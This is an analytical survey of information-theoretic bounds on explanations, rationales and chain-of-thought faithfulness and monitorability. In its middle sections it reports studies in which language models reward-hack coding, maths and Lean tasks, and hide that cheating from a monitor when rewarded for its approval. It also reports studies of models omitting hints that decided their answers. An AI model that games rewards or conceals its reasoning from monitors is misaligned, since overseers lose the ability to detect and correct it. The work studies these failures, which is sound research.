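A deeper problem is that the baseline's vacuous sentence already contains the answer. A reader who can pick the answer out of it has nothing left to learn, so every rationale should score zero. REV gives positive scores only to the extent that its evaluator fails to pick out the answer. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and adds that the evaluators never see the original question. In its experiment, a "rationale" that only restated the question scored 0.436, more than any rationale in the paper's main comparisons.

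REV also trains its evaluators on human-written rationales but uses them to score text written by models. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that an average is not strictly V-information if it is taken over a different distribution from the one the predictor was trained on.

### RORA: removing the leaked answer

Jiang and colleagues built RORA to give rationales no credit for leaking the answer. A small classifier first learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and the words it relies on most count as leaks. A language model then writes a version of each rationale for every possible answer, changing those words to suit it. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it toward predictions that work equally well on each. Relying on the leaked words doesn't help the evaluator, because they suggest a different answer in each version. The score is how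 much better the evaluator predicts the answer than a model that sees only the question.

Blanking out the leaked words would not be enough, because a reader could sometimes infer them from the surrounding text. In English, for example, a blank before a verb in an unexpected form suggests that the missing words were something like "did not".

The main test used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Each comes with a list of relevant facts, which served as the good rationale. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the sentence "The answer is True" (or False), with the facts followed by that sentence, and with a vacuous restatement:

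| Rationale | Conditional V-information given the question | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts plus answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Vacuous restatement | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Answer only | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

When the rationale states the answer, the score in the first column is close to its maximum, which is 0.69 nats for an evenly split yes-or-no answer. REV also ranks the bare answer above the facts. Only RORA scores the facts about the same with and without the answer, and well above the two empty rationales. On ECQA, where the possible answers differ from question to question, REV also ranked the rationales correctly.

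RORA's scores also matched human ratings better than REV's did. People rated rationales that four language models had written for 229 questions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with RORA's scores and 0.05 with REV's. A correlation of 0.36 still leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

RORA's scores depend on how strictly it detects and penalizes leaks. Lowering the detection threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the vacuous restatement's score from substantial to about zero, and a very strong penalty brought every score close to zero. If a simple classifier can use something in a rationale, RORA treats it as a leak, so a rationale could lose credit for a good reason when the decisive fact is a single word. RORA is designed to discount the part of an explanation that is easiest to use, even though V-information normally gives explanations credit for being easy to use.

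Even without leaks, the scores may reflect something other than quality. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between usable information and average rationale length. The correlation is across only seven datasets, so it may arise because some tasks need longer rationales. One estimate was −0.22. True V-information cannot be negative, so this suggests that the trained predictors were far from the best in their class.

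### Relevance and informativeness

Zhu and Rudzicz measure an explanation's relevance, I(X;E), which is the information it shares with the input, and its informativeness, I(Y;E), which is the information it shares with the answer. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, a paraphrase of half the input may be relevant but contain little information about the answer, while "the answer is yes" is informative but barely relevant.

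They compared two kinds of explanation on e-SNLI: words that people had highlighted in the input, and sentences that ChatGPT wrote after being told the correct label. They used a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, then estimated relevance with InfoNCE, the contrastive method, and informativeness with V-information.

The choice of embedding greatly changed the results. The same highlighted words had a relevance of 3.41 nats with OpenAI's embedding and 0.06 with that of RoBERTa, an older language model. With these two embeddings, informativeness was at most 0.03 nats for either kind of explanation, although a choice among three labels can carry up to 1.10. Such low figures probably reflect the embeddings and the predictors more than the explanations, especially as ChatGPT was given the label.

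Relevance largely tracked overlap in wording and meaning, which accounted for 57% to 60% of its variance for ChatGPT's sentences with two of the three embeddings. Another language model's scores for the quality of the reasoning accounted for at most 21% of the variance in informativeness. Zhu and Rudzicz also report a slight trade-off between relevance and informativeness in ChatGPT's sentences but not in the highlighted words. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because the two correlations were almost identical with OpenAI's embedding (−0.056 and −0.059), and the sign for the highlighted words changed with the embedding.

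### Usable, but used by what?

Restricting the reader helps because an encrypted explanation no longer gets credit, and because sufficiency and necessity become measurable for simple classes of readers. But every figure is relative to V, the chosen class of readers, and in the work on rationales V is another neural network. When Chen, Brahman and colleagues tried four evaluators, the ranking of the four kinds of rationale stayed the same but the measured amounts changed. A network's success with a text also doesn't prove that a person could use it.

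Usable information also doesn't show what the model used. Human-written rationales got the highest REV score on three of its four datasets, but people wrote them to justify the correct answer, and they don't describe any model's computation. In the copied-feature example, X3 gives even a linear reader the full bit about the output, although the model uses only X1. The full stops and commas that encoded a film review's verdict are just as usable to a reader who has seen enough examples. Choosing a smaller V can make a code like that unreadable, but it doesn't help distinguish X1 from X3, because the two are equally easy to read.

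## What can the bounds say about a language model's written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a rationale written to justify a finished answer, a chain of thought can help cause the answer, because it is part of the model's input when the model produces the answer. But the input also includes the question, so the model may reach an answer without using the reasoning.

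Developers often use a second model, called a monitor, to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. Information theory can bound how much a monitor learns from the reasoning, but it is less clear whether the theory can establish that the reasoning reports what the answer depended on.

### How much a monitor can gain

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use four variables to study what a monitor can learn. X is the prompt, Z is the model's written reasoning, O is the model's output, and Y is a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The model writes Z after reading X, then writes O after reading X and Z. Y depends only on X and O.

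Now compare an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt with one that also reads the reasoning. The one with the reasoning is at least as accurate, since it can always ignore the extra text, and its advantage is at most

√(2·I(Y;Z|X)),

with the information in nats.

The proof uses an ideal monitor, which guesses the most probable value of Y. Given a prompt x and reasoning z, it is right with probability max p(y|x,z), while a monitor that sees only the prompt is right with probability max p(y|x). The difference between these probabilities is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2D), where D is the divergence between the distributions in nats. The average of D over prompts and reasoning texts is I(Y;Z|X). Because the square root function is concave, the average advantage is at most √(2I(Y;Z|X)).

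For a monitor to gain 20 percentage points of accuracy, the reasoning must therefore carry at least 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats about the property. If the property is yes-or-no, an ideal guess from the prompt alone is right at least half the time, so no monitor can gain more than 50 points. The bound reaches 50 points at 0.125 nats, so it is uninformative from there up to 0.69 nats, the most the reasoning could carry.

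A small change to the proof halves the bound. The probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, so if one value of Y becomes more probable, the others together lose the same amount of probability. Any single probability can therefore differ between the distributions by at most half the sum of the absolute differences. The limit becomes √(I(Y;Z|X)/2), so a gain of 20 points requires at least 0.08 nats.

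Information doesn't guarantee a gain, however. Suppose 10% of programs cheat, and the reasoning divides them into two equal groups, one in which 20% cheat and one in which none do. The reasoning carries 0.07 nats about cheating, but "no cheating" is the best guess in both groups, so accuracy stays at 90%. (An overseer could still save time by inspecting only the group with cheats.)

An auditor who can run the model can estimate I(Y;Z|X) even if no text repeats in the data. The auditor fixes a prompt and its reasoning, generates many outputs, and counts how many have the property. But someone has to judge each output, and anyone who could do that reliably and with little effort could check the outputs directly. In theory, reading the output is at least as good as reading the reasoning, because Y depends only on the prompt and the output. But a limited monitor may find a plan to cheat easier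 to spot in plain words than in code, in which case the reasoning gives that monitor more usable information than the output does.

### Informative reasoning that doesn't help a monitor

A measure that needs no labels for Y is I(O;Z|X), the information that the reasoning carries about the whole output once the prompt is known. This is the informational necessity of the reasoning, with the prompt as the rest of the input. Because Y depends only on the prompt and the output, the chain rule for mutual information gives

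I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

The last term is information about everything in the output other than the property. If the total is zero, I(Y;Z|X) is also zero, and reading the reasoning can't help predict the property. But a positive total may consist entirely of the last term. Suppose the reasoning determines whether a program will use a loop or recursion, but the model decides whether to cheat only when it writes the code. If both choices are coin flips, the reasoning carries at least 1 bit of information about the output but no information about cheating.

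This result weakens the common argument that reasoning is easy to monitor when a model can't do the task without it. Such reasoning must carry information about the output, but that information may not concern the property the monitor is looking for. Anwar and colleagues expect monitors to do best on broad features of a plan. For example, the reasoning may describe a correct recursive algorithm but not determine the coding detail that will make the program run out of memory.

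Real monitors also make errors. A monitor has to predict what output the reasoning will lead to and then judge whether that output has the property. Anwar and colleagues call the prediction error the information gap, and define it as the average divergence between the model's true distribution of outputs, given the prompt and reasoning, and the distribution the monitor predicts. The elicitation error is the average divergence between the correct judgement of an output and the monitor's judgement. If the two errors add up to ε nats, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal.

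A model that monitors itself has no information gap if it predicts outputs from its own distribution, but it can still misjudge them. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which can be distracted by misleading rationalisations. The bound is too loose to certify a good monitor, since it allows a loss of 28 percentage points even if each error is only 0.02 nats.

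### Training models to write informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, on three tasks with loopholes:

- In the coding task, the reward depended only on two tests that the model could see, so it could write code that worked just for those tests.
- In the mathematics task, any negative number earned the same reward as the correct answer.
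- In the formalisation task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Any translation that compiled earned the reward, even a trivial statement.

The monitor was another model of similar size that read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating. In some runs, the model earned extra reward when the monitor judged it honest. The researchers then added an information reward, which compares the output's probability given the reasoning that preceded it with its average probability given 16 reasoning texts for the same prompt. This reward is high when the output depends on that particular reasoning. The reward is a contrastive estimate, so it can't exceed ln 16, about 2.8 nats.

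The table gives results at the end of training. Coverage is how completely the reasoning accounts for the output, scored from 0 to 4 by another language model.

| Task | Reward | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Task only | 92% | 96% | 0.8 |
| Code | Task and monitor | 28% | 72% | 1.7 |
| Code | Task, monitor and information | 89% | 12% | 2.6 |
| Mathematics | Task only | 32% | 99% | 2.1 |
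| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 6% | 97% | 3.3 |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor and information | 94% | 1% | 3.3 |
| Formalisation | Task only | 16% | 85% | 1.0 |
| Formalisation | Task and monitor | 1% | 98% | 1.0 |
| Formalisation | Task, monitor and information | 51% | 26% | 2.5 |

In mathematics and formalisation, the models learned to cheat without showing it in their reasoning even when they were not rewarded for satisfying the monitor. Rewarding them for a favourable verdict from the monitor lowered its accuracy on all three tasks. The information reward raised accuracy again and sharply reduced cheating. For comparison, a reward based on the true labels gave a monitor accuracy of 94% for code and mathematics and 81% for formalisation.

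The accuracy figures don't show that the reasoning helped to catch the cheating that remained. With so little cheating left, a monitor that always answered "honest" would have been right about 88%, 99% and 74% of the time on the three tasks, if outputs that failed to earn the task reward count as honest. The real monitor did about as well on code and worse on the other two. The framework defines a gain as an improvement over the best monitor that reads only the prompt, and that monitor would be at least as accurate as one that always answers "honest".

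The drop in cheating is a clearer success. One plausible reason is that a trivial theorem is about equally probable whatever reasoning precedes it, so it receives almost no information reward.

When the models were rewarded for satisfying the monitor but had no information reward, the estimated information and the monitor's accuracy tended to move together during training on code (rank correlation 0.93) and mathematics (0.87), but not on formalisation (−0.1). Each correlation compares two smoothed curves over time, and two quantities that both decline during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

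In the final figures for code, the estimated information was close to zero both with the task reward alone (0.002 nats) and with the monitor's reward added (0.004 nats), but monitor accuracy was 92% in one case and 28% in the other. If a model always cheats in the same way and always admits it, its reasoning carries almost no information about its output, but the model is easy to monitor.

Anwar and colleagues analyse the information reward in an idealised case where training only adds text to the reasoning. They prove that an ideal monitor's log loss then can't increase for any property of the output. If the added text carries new information about the output, the loss must decrease for at least one property, though not necessarily the one an overseer cares about. They found little gaming of the reward but acknowledge that a model could in principle earn it without becoming easier to monitor.

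### Did the answer come through the reasoning?

This framework covers properties of outputs. Anwar and colleagues say it may not apply when the aim is to monitor the process behind an output or the model itself. Two runs can give the same answer to the same prompt, one by solving the problem and the other by copying a hint. Faithfulness depends on this difference, but "the model relied on the hint" can't serve as Y because the prompt and answer are the same in both runs.

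*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) studies the process instead. It defines reasoning as faithful if the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt to the answer only through the reasoning. With O now standing for the answer, the reasoning must be sufficient (low H(O|Z)), complete, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known (I(X;O|Z) close to zero), and necessary, meaning that altering the reasoning changes the answer.

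Jia and colleagues describe these conditions as logically independent, but perfectly sufficient reasoning, like any perfectly sufficient explanation, always screens off the prompt.

All three conditions can also hold for misleading reasoning. Suppose a prompt contains a hint that names one of four options at random. The model always writes an argument for that option without mentioning the hint, then takes its answer from that argument. The argument determines the answer, so the prompt adds no further information, and an argument for another option would have led to a different answer. But someone who reads only the argument would not learn that the hint decided the answer. Anwar and colleagues' measure, I(O;Z|X), is zero in this example because the prompt already determines the answer. The reasoning is therefore necessary in the interventional sense but not in the informational sense.

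Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the reasoning to a separate reference model and calculating the entropy of its prediction of the answer. As defined, this measure isn't a cross-entropy certificate, because a confident prediction of the wrong answer would also have low entropy.

The test for screening off blocks the model's direct access to the prompt while it answers and measures how far its answer probabilities diverge from its usual ones. The test for necessity blocks access to the reasoning instead. Because the blocked model is only one possible predictor of the answer, the divergence averaged over cases is an upper bound on I(X;O|Z) in the first test and on I(O;Z|X) in the second. These bounds can therefore certify screening off but not necessity, since a high divergence may only mean that the model behaves oddly without access to its reasoning.

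They also use gradients to calculate how much of the answer's sensitivity to small changes comes from the prompt and how much from the reasoning. These scores aren't in bits and don't bound any information. The scores add up sensitivity over words, so longer reasoning may score higher just because it has more words.

To check the scores, Jia and colleagues gave two models difficult science questions with hints and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, the reasoning was faithful in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient scores also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but the divergence score for necessity ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher. With only two models, a score has an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck, so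 a correct ranking is weaker evidence for a score than a wrong ranking is against it.

Jia and colleagues also tried to make reasoning more faithful by changing how a model learns from its rewards. In one method, only the words of the reasoning contribute directly to updating the model's parameters. They tested it on a code-repair task in which models learned to hard-code the answers to visible tests. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never mentioned the hard-coding. With the new method, the models still hard-coded answers, but their reasoning usually showed it.

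The evidence from Jia and colleagues' arithmetic task is harder to interpret. They counted a hint as mentioned if its value appeared in the reasoning. But three-quarters of the hints were correct, so reasoning that worked out the right answer would usually count as mentioning the hint. In a stronger test, they changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the reasoning. After ordinary training, the answer came to depend more on the value in the prompt. With three of their four methods, it depended about as much or more on the value in the reasoning.

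### Does written reasoning explain the answer?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's answer unless other evidence confirms it. They say each step should matter to the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, and the text should include every critical cause, though not every internal computation. They also ask for sound steps, but acknowledge that an accurate account of bad reasoning could still be faithful.

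Barez and colleagues review experiments in which models failed these requirements. In one, arranging multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, but the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Another tested two models from early 2025 by planting an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%. Models can also correct mistakes without saying so, for example by calculating the long side of a triangle as 16 and then using the correct value of 13. Barez and colleagues think such failures are likely to persist because these models compute along many parallel paths, while a text can follow only one at a time.

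They worry that researchers rely on the text anyway. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The share was 40% for medical papers, but there were only 35. An earlier version, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), estimated that almost 25% of papers treated chain of thought as a way to interpret models.

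Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint makes reasoning incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. In their main experiments, the usual hint test classed at least 80% of cases as unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of them in many settings and in up to 60% in one. They also made one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, unlearn individual reasoning steps. Among the cases classed as unfaithful that they could test this way, at least half had a step that affected the answer.

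They also generated many reasoning texts for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single texts omit the hint because they are compressed. But if the attempts are independent and the model is equally likely to mention the hint on every question, a 13% chance per attempt would give the same result. An overseer usually reads only one text, which would then omit the hint 87% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference for the smaller models when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata.

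Their strongest evidence comes from swapping texts between prompts. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention the hint. When they gave the model this reasoning with the original prompt, which had no hint, the hinted answer became more likely, so the hint had worked partly through the reasoning. Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original reasoning often had an effect of similar size, so in those cases the prompt also affected the answer without going through the reasoning.

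These results confirm Zaman and Srivastava's claim that reasoning can help cause an answer even when it omits a hint. But calling the omission incompleteness doesn't help a reader who needs to know whether the hint decided the answer. Their automated judge was poor at recognising mentions of the hint, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's wording, and their conclusions didn't change. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

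More recent work supports their call for tests that intervene on the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when it reasoned first. When the overlap was high, the chance that the shared concepts strongly affected the answer was only 8% above the baseline. In a case study, some concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

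A different reply is that overseers may not need full faithfulness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggesting that the reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. It recommends treating the text as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning, rather than as a narrative of its thinking. Barez and colleagues also support using the text for monitoring, since a monitor can benefit even if it reveals only part of a harmful plan.

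## Are there limits that no explanation method can escape?

Most of the failures so far are specific to particular methods, scores or estimators. Amoukou and Brunel (2025) also show, in *Regional Explanations*, that LIME and local Shapley values can't reliably detect which features matter for a prediction, even with exact computation and independent features. A better method might avoid such failures. Other recent work argues for limits on whole families of methods, including limits on how much an explanation of one decision reveals about the rest of the model, how many queries a method needs, and how long an accurate description must be.

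### Explanations that rule nothing out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, judge an explanation by what it rules out. The reader starts with a class F of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Once the reader learns the model's output for one input, x₀, only the functions in F that give that output for x₀ remain. The explanation narrows these to the functions for which it would also be correct. The explanation is informative if this further narrowing lowers the complexity of the set.

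They use Rademacher complexity, the measure of how well a class can match random noise that also appeared in the guarantee for V-information:

R_n(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

The n inputs xᵢ come from the data distribution, and each σᵢ is a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two bits is 1, and all four inputs are equally likely. Suppose also that F contains every yes-or-no function of two bits, with outputs written as ±1, and that n = 1. Once the reader knows the output for (1,0), some function in F can still match any label on the other three inputs, so the complexity is 3/4. The explanation "whenever X1 is 1, the output is 1" also fixes the output for (1,1), which lowers the complexity to 1/2. An explanation that only restates the output leaves it at 3/4. Günther and colleagues point out that such a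 restatement meets many published criteria for a good explanation, although it tells the reader nothing new.

Their main results depend on how large the class is:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, all polynomials | linear functions, functions with bounded and slowly changing gradients |
| SHAP | trees of unlimited depth | trees of limited depth |
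| Rule that holds for most of a region | trees of unlimited depth | trees of limited depth |
| Rule that holds for all of a region | – | trees of unlimited depth |
| Some input with a different output | trees of unlimited depth, all continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| Nearest input with a different output | – | trees of unlimited depth, all continuous functions |

The proof for gradients takes the function that best fits the random labels and changes it only in a small neighbourhood of x₀, to give it the required gradient there. None of the n inputs lies in that neighbourhood, so the fit doesn't change. SHAP values at x₀ also depend on the model's outputs further away, but only on its average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample using regions too small to contain such inputs, and still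 have the right average output.

Besides restricting the class, a developer can add information to the explanation. A gradient becomes informative for all functions with bounded gradients if the explanation also gives a radius within which the gradient is guaranteed to change slowly. The nearest input to x₀ with a different output is similarly informative, because every input closer to x₀ must get the same output as x₀. Practical methods search for a nearby input with a different output but don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

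An explanation can be formally "not informative" and still help a reader predict decisions. Suppose an explanation correctly says that 99% of applicants with a recent default get the same decision as this one. A reader can then predict the decision for another such applicant with 99% accuracy, which leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty. For trees of unlimited depth, the explanation still counts as uninformative, because Rademacher complexity is based on the best-fitting function chosen after the sample is drawn. For any finite sample, some deep tree will fit it while confining the exceptions to regions so small that the 99% figure still holds. Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce tangible information from current local explanations unless the developer vouches for a simple model or a stable explanation, but this is too strong for rules whose precision is known.

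An explanation can also be faithful and still count as uninformative. If a model adds up a separate deep tree for each feature, SHAP correctly reports how far each feature's contribution is from its average, but it counts as uninformative. Or suppose a reader knows that a model outputs either X1 or its exact copy X3. A correct statement that the model reads X1 rules out X3, but the complexity doesn't change because the two candidates agree on all real data.

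Günther and colleagues add that uninformative explanations remain uninformative when combined, however many there are. This is true of gradients, because the function can bend around each input separately. It isn't true in general, because one explanation could be an encrypted fact about the model and another could be the key to decrypt it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who pool many decisions and explanations to check them for consistency, and proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes.

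### How many queries does an explanation need?

*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats LIME and SHAP's queries to a model as communication over a noisy channel. Each query replaces a random set of features with baseline values. The correct explanation is the message, each model output carries some information about it, and the explanation method tries to decode it from those outputs.

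Suppose the message is a set of exactly k features out of d, with every such set equally likely. If M is the number of possible sets ("d choose k"), identifying the right one takes log₂ M bits. If each output carries at most c bits, T outputs carry at most Tc. By Fano's inequality, the chance of naming the wrong set is then at least 1 − (Tc + 1)/log₂ M, so for large M, reliable identification takes at least about

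T = (log₂ M)/c

queries. Karakaya and Ercetin state a stronger version, in which the chance of error approaches 1 as the problem grows if the number of queries stays a fixed proportion below this minimum.

To find c, they assume that each output is the sum of the visible features' effects plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. An output then carries at most ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits, where V is the variance of the summed effects over the possible explanations.

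In their test case, two of 12 features matter, each effect comes from a standard normal distribution, and σ is 0.1. There are 66 possible pairs, so the message has 6.04 bits. V is at most 2, which gives c = 3.83 bits and a minimum of two queries. With σ = 1, c falls to 0.79 bits and the minimum rises to eight queries.

Two queries would not be enough, because some of the bits describe the sizes of the effects instead of which features have them. The query that carries the full 3.83 bits shows every feature at once, so it can't help identify the pair. Even without noise and with the two sizes, a and b, known in advance, each output could only be 0, a, b or a + b. Three outputs have 64 possible combinations, too few to distinguish 66 pairs, so at least four queries are necessary.

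Karakaya and Ercetin compared three decoders on this case. An exhaustive search over all 66 pairs began to succeed roughly when their estimate of the total information from the queries reached 6.04 bits. A sparse regression like LIME's needed more queries, and an ordinary regression like that of KernelSHAP, a common method for computing SHAP values, needed the most.

The assumption of noise is questionable because many models always give the same output for the same input. For those models, σ is zero and the formula sets no minimum. Karakaya and Ercetin also treat the model's departures from additivity as Gaussian noise, and call this a worst case that gives a lower bound on the channel's capacity. But an impossibility result needs an upper bound on capacity, so the real minimum could be lower than they calculate. If the model returns only yes or no, there is a limit that doesn't depend on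 noise. Each output carries at most 1 bit, so identifying one of 66 pairs with certainty takes at least seven queries.

The bound also requires the explainer to choose what to hide without already knowing the explanation. The proof drops a term for the information in the choice of masks because the term can't be negative, but dropping a nonnegative term can't establish an upper bound. The bound still holds for real methods, since the term is zero if masks are random or depend only on earlier outputs. But if someone who knew the explanation chose the masks, the choice itself could encode it, just as full stops and commas encoded a film review's verdict.

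Queries also can't recover an additive explanation if the model doesn't have one. In the XOR model, with input (1,1) and hidden bits set to 0, a regression on equally likely masks gives both bits a weight of zero, however many queries it uses.

Karakaya and Ercetin divided a photograph into more and more segments while keeping the number of queries at 300. The model's output was the total brightness inside a rectangle around a face, plus noise. The explanations matched the rectangle well when there were few segments, but the match collapsed as the number of segments approached 300. They interpret the collapse as the point where the message exceeds the channel's capacity. But a regression has trouble at that point anyway, because it has as many unknowns as equations.

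The correct answer was also a rectangle, not an arbitrary set of segments. On a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, identifying an arbitrary set of 400 pixels takes about 2,400 bits, while identifying a rectangle takes at most 25. A decoder designed to look for a rectangle might have succeeded where the regression failed.

### How short can an accurate explanation be?

Karakaya and Ercetin contrast their limit with one based on Kolmogorov complexity, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the model f. The explanation is a program, g, meant to reproduce the model's outputs. If K(g) is less than K(f), then g must differ from f on at least one input, since otherwise g would be a shorter program for f.

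This argument is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definition and guarantees only one error. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a recent default and accepts everyone else, except for one applicant whose file is a random string of 1,000 bits. An exact program must identify that file, which takes about 1,000 bits. The rule about defaults is far shorter and wrong only about that applicant. Karakaya and Ercetin summarise the result by saying that a much simpler explanation must have a non-negligible error, but this follows only if error is measured as the worst case over all inputs.

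A complicated task doesn't necessarily require a long explanation. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove this in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* by starting with a simple model and shifting a little probability between two outcomes that require very long descriptions. The resulting target distribution can have arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity. Yet the simple model's log loss on it is close to the best possible, and the model has a much shorter, completely faithful explanation.

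Stronger limits hold for models without any pattern. Suppose coin flips determine a model's table of yes-or-no outputs for all n-bit inputs. For large n, almost certainly, every program shorter than about 18% of the table errs on at least a quarter of the inputs, because there are too few short programs for one of them to match three-quarters of the table by luck. The 18% can't be raised to nearly the whole table, because a program that stores three-quarters of the outputs and answers "yes" for the rest errs on only about an eighth of the inputs. Trained models have patterns, so this result doesn't apply to them directly.

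A more ambitious argument assumes that a short program can have only a few different outputs, and therefore that the mutual information I(X;g(X)) can exceed K(g) by at most a constant. If K(g) is well below I(X;f(X)), the explanation g would then have to lose information and make errors.

The identity map, which returns its input unchanged, is a counterexample to the argument. If X consists of 1,000 fair bits, the identity map preserves all 1,000 bits of information, but its program is very short and stays the same length for longer inputs. This is consistent with the definitions, because K(g) measures the program and not its input, and the output gets its information from the input. If the model is also the identity map, this short program explains it without errors, although the argument implies that it must make some.

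The argument also assumes the chain X → f(X) → g(X), in which the explanation program receives only the model's output, but the program works from X. Even if every step were valid, the argument would not apply to yes-or-no decisions, because their outputs contain at most 1 bit of information and no useful program is shorter than that.

A similar bound does hold for messages. A text of L bits has at most 2^L possible versions, so it can carry at most L bits of information about a decision, a model or anything else.

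### Explaining one decision

These limits apply to different tasks. Günther and colleagues' result limits what a reader can infer from one explanation about the model's behaviour elsewhere. The query bound limits how well an outsider can recover an explanation by querying the model, much as the ln N ceiling limits what anyone can prove about mutual information from samples. The Kolmogorov argument limits how short an exact description of the whole model can be.

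Günther and colleagues consider the objection that a local explanation is meant to account for a single decision, not to help anyone reconstruct the model. They reply that explanation methods probe the model at other inputs, so each explanation restricts what the model can do there. This is a good reason to judge a method by many of its explanations, but an account of one decision can still be faithful even if it reveals little about the others.

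Suppose a decision tree asks 30 yes-or-no questions before each decision, and each question depends on the earlier answers. The tree has about a billion possible paths, and a coin flip determined the decision at the end of each one. An exact description of this model takes about a billion bits. But each decision depends on only 30 answers, so listing them explains it completely. Anyone who has the tree can read them off without any queries. The list also counts as informative in Günther and colleagues' sense, even for trees of unlimited depth, because everyone with the same answers gets the same decision.

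A short program can also make decisions that depend on every bit of its input. A program that checks whether the number of 1s among 1,000 bits is odd fits on one line. But changing any one bit changes its output, so no set of fewer than 1,000 bits is a sufficient reason for any of its decisions.

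## Do the bounds track what human overseers need?

An explanation can be accurate and informative without helping the person who reads it. An overseer, such as a bank employee who reviews a credit model's decisions, uses explanations to predict the model's behavior on new inputs, notice rare failures, find causes that someone can correct, and decide whether to trust a particular output. The bounds help with some of these tasks much more than others, and they were not designed for any of them.

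### Predicting, correcting and trusting

The sufficiency certificate limits the uncertainty about f(X) that remains after reading the explanation of X. But an overseer usually sees the output next to the explanation, so there is no uncertainty left to reduce. Information about the output on some other input, X′, would be more useful. The natural measure is

I(f(X′); E | X, f(X), X′),

where E is still the explanation of X. For a fixed deterministic model, this is always zero, because X′ determines f(X′) and mutual information assumes a reader who can work it out. Explanations help people predict a model only because people don't know the model or can't compute what it will do. A useful measure therefore has to include the reader's uncertainty about the model, as Günther and colleagues do with their class of candidate functions, or restrict the reader, as V-information does.

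The bounds do not help overseers find a cause to correct. In the copied-feature example, X3 is a perfectly sufficient explanation, but correcting an error in X3 would not change the output, because the model reads only X1.

The bounds are averages, which makes them hard to apply to a single case. The earlier certificate guarantees that explanations leave out at most 0.19 bits of a yes-or-no output on average. Since uncertainty is never negative, at most 38% of the explanations can leave out half a bit or more, and at most 19% can leave out the full bit. These are large shares for someone who has to act on one explanation. A well-calibrated predictor's confidence can help identify explanations that leave out a lot. But trust also depends on whether the output is right, and an explanation can determine the model's output perfectly in exactly the cases where the model is wrong.

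### One failure in 10,000 inputs

Suppose a model fails on one input in 10,000, and let W be 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise. The uncertainty about W is

H(W) = 0.0001 × log₂(10,000) + 0.9999 × log₂(1/0.9999) ≈ 0.0015 bits per input.

The mutual information bound limits how much any explanation can convey about when the model fails. Identifying the one bad input among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, but mutual information averages those bits over all 10,000 inputs.

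An explanation can miss every failure of a model and still keep almost all the information about its output. Suppose a credit model refuses applicants with a recent default, who make up half of the total, and accepts everyone else. A fault in how it reads dates reverses the decision for one applicant in 10,000, equally often in both groups. An explanation that reports only whether the applicant had a recent default still carries 0.9985 bits of the output's 1 bit of information.

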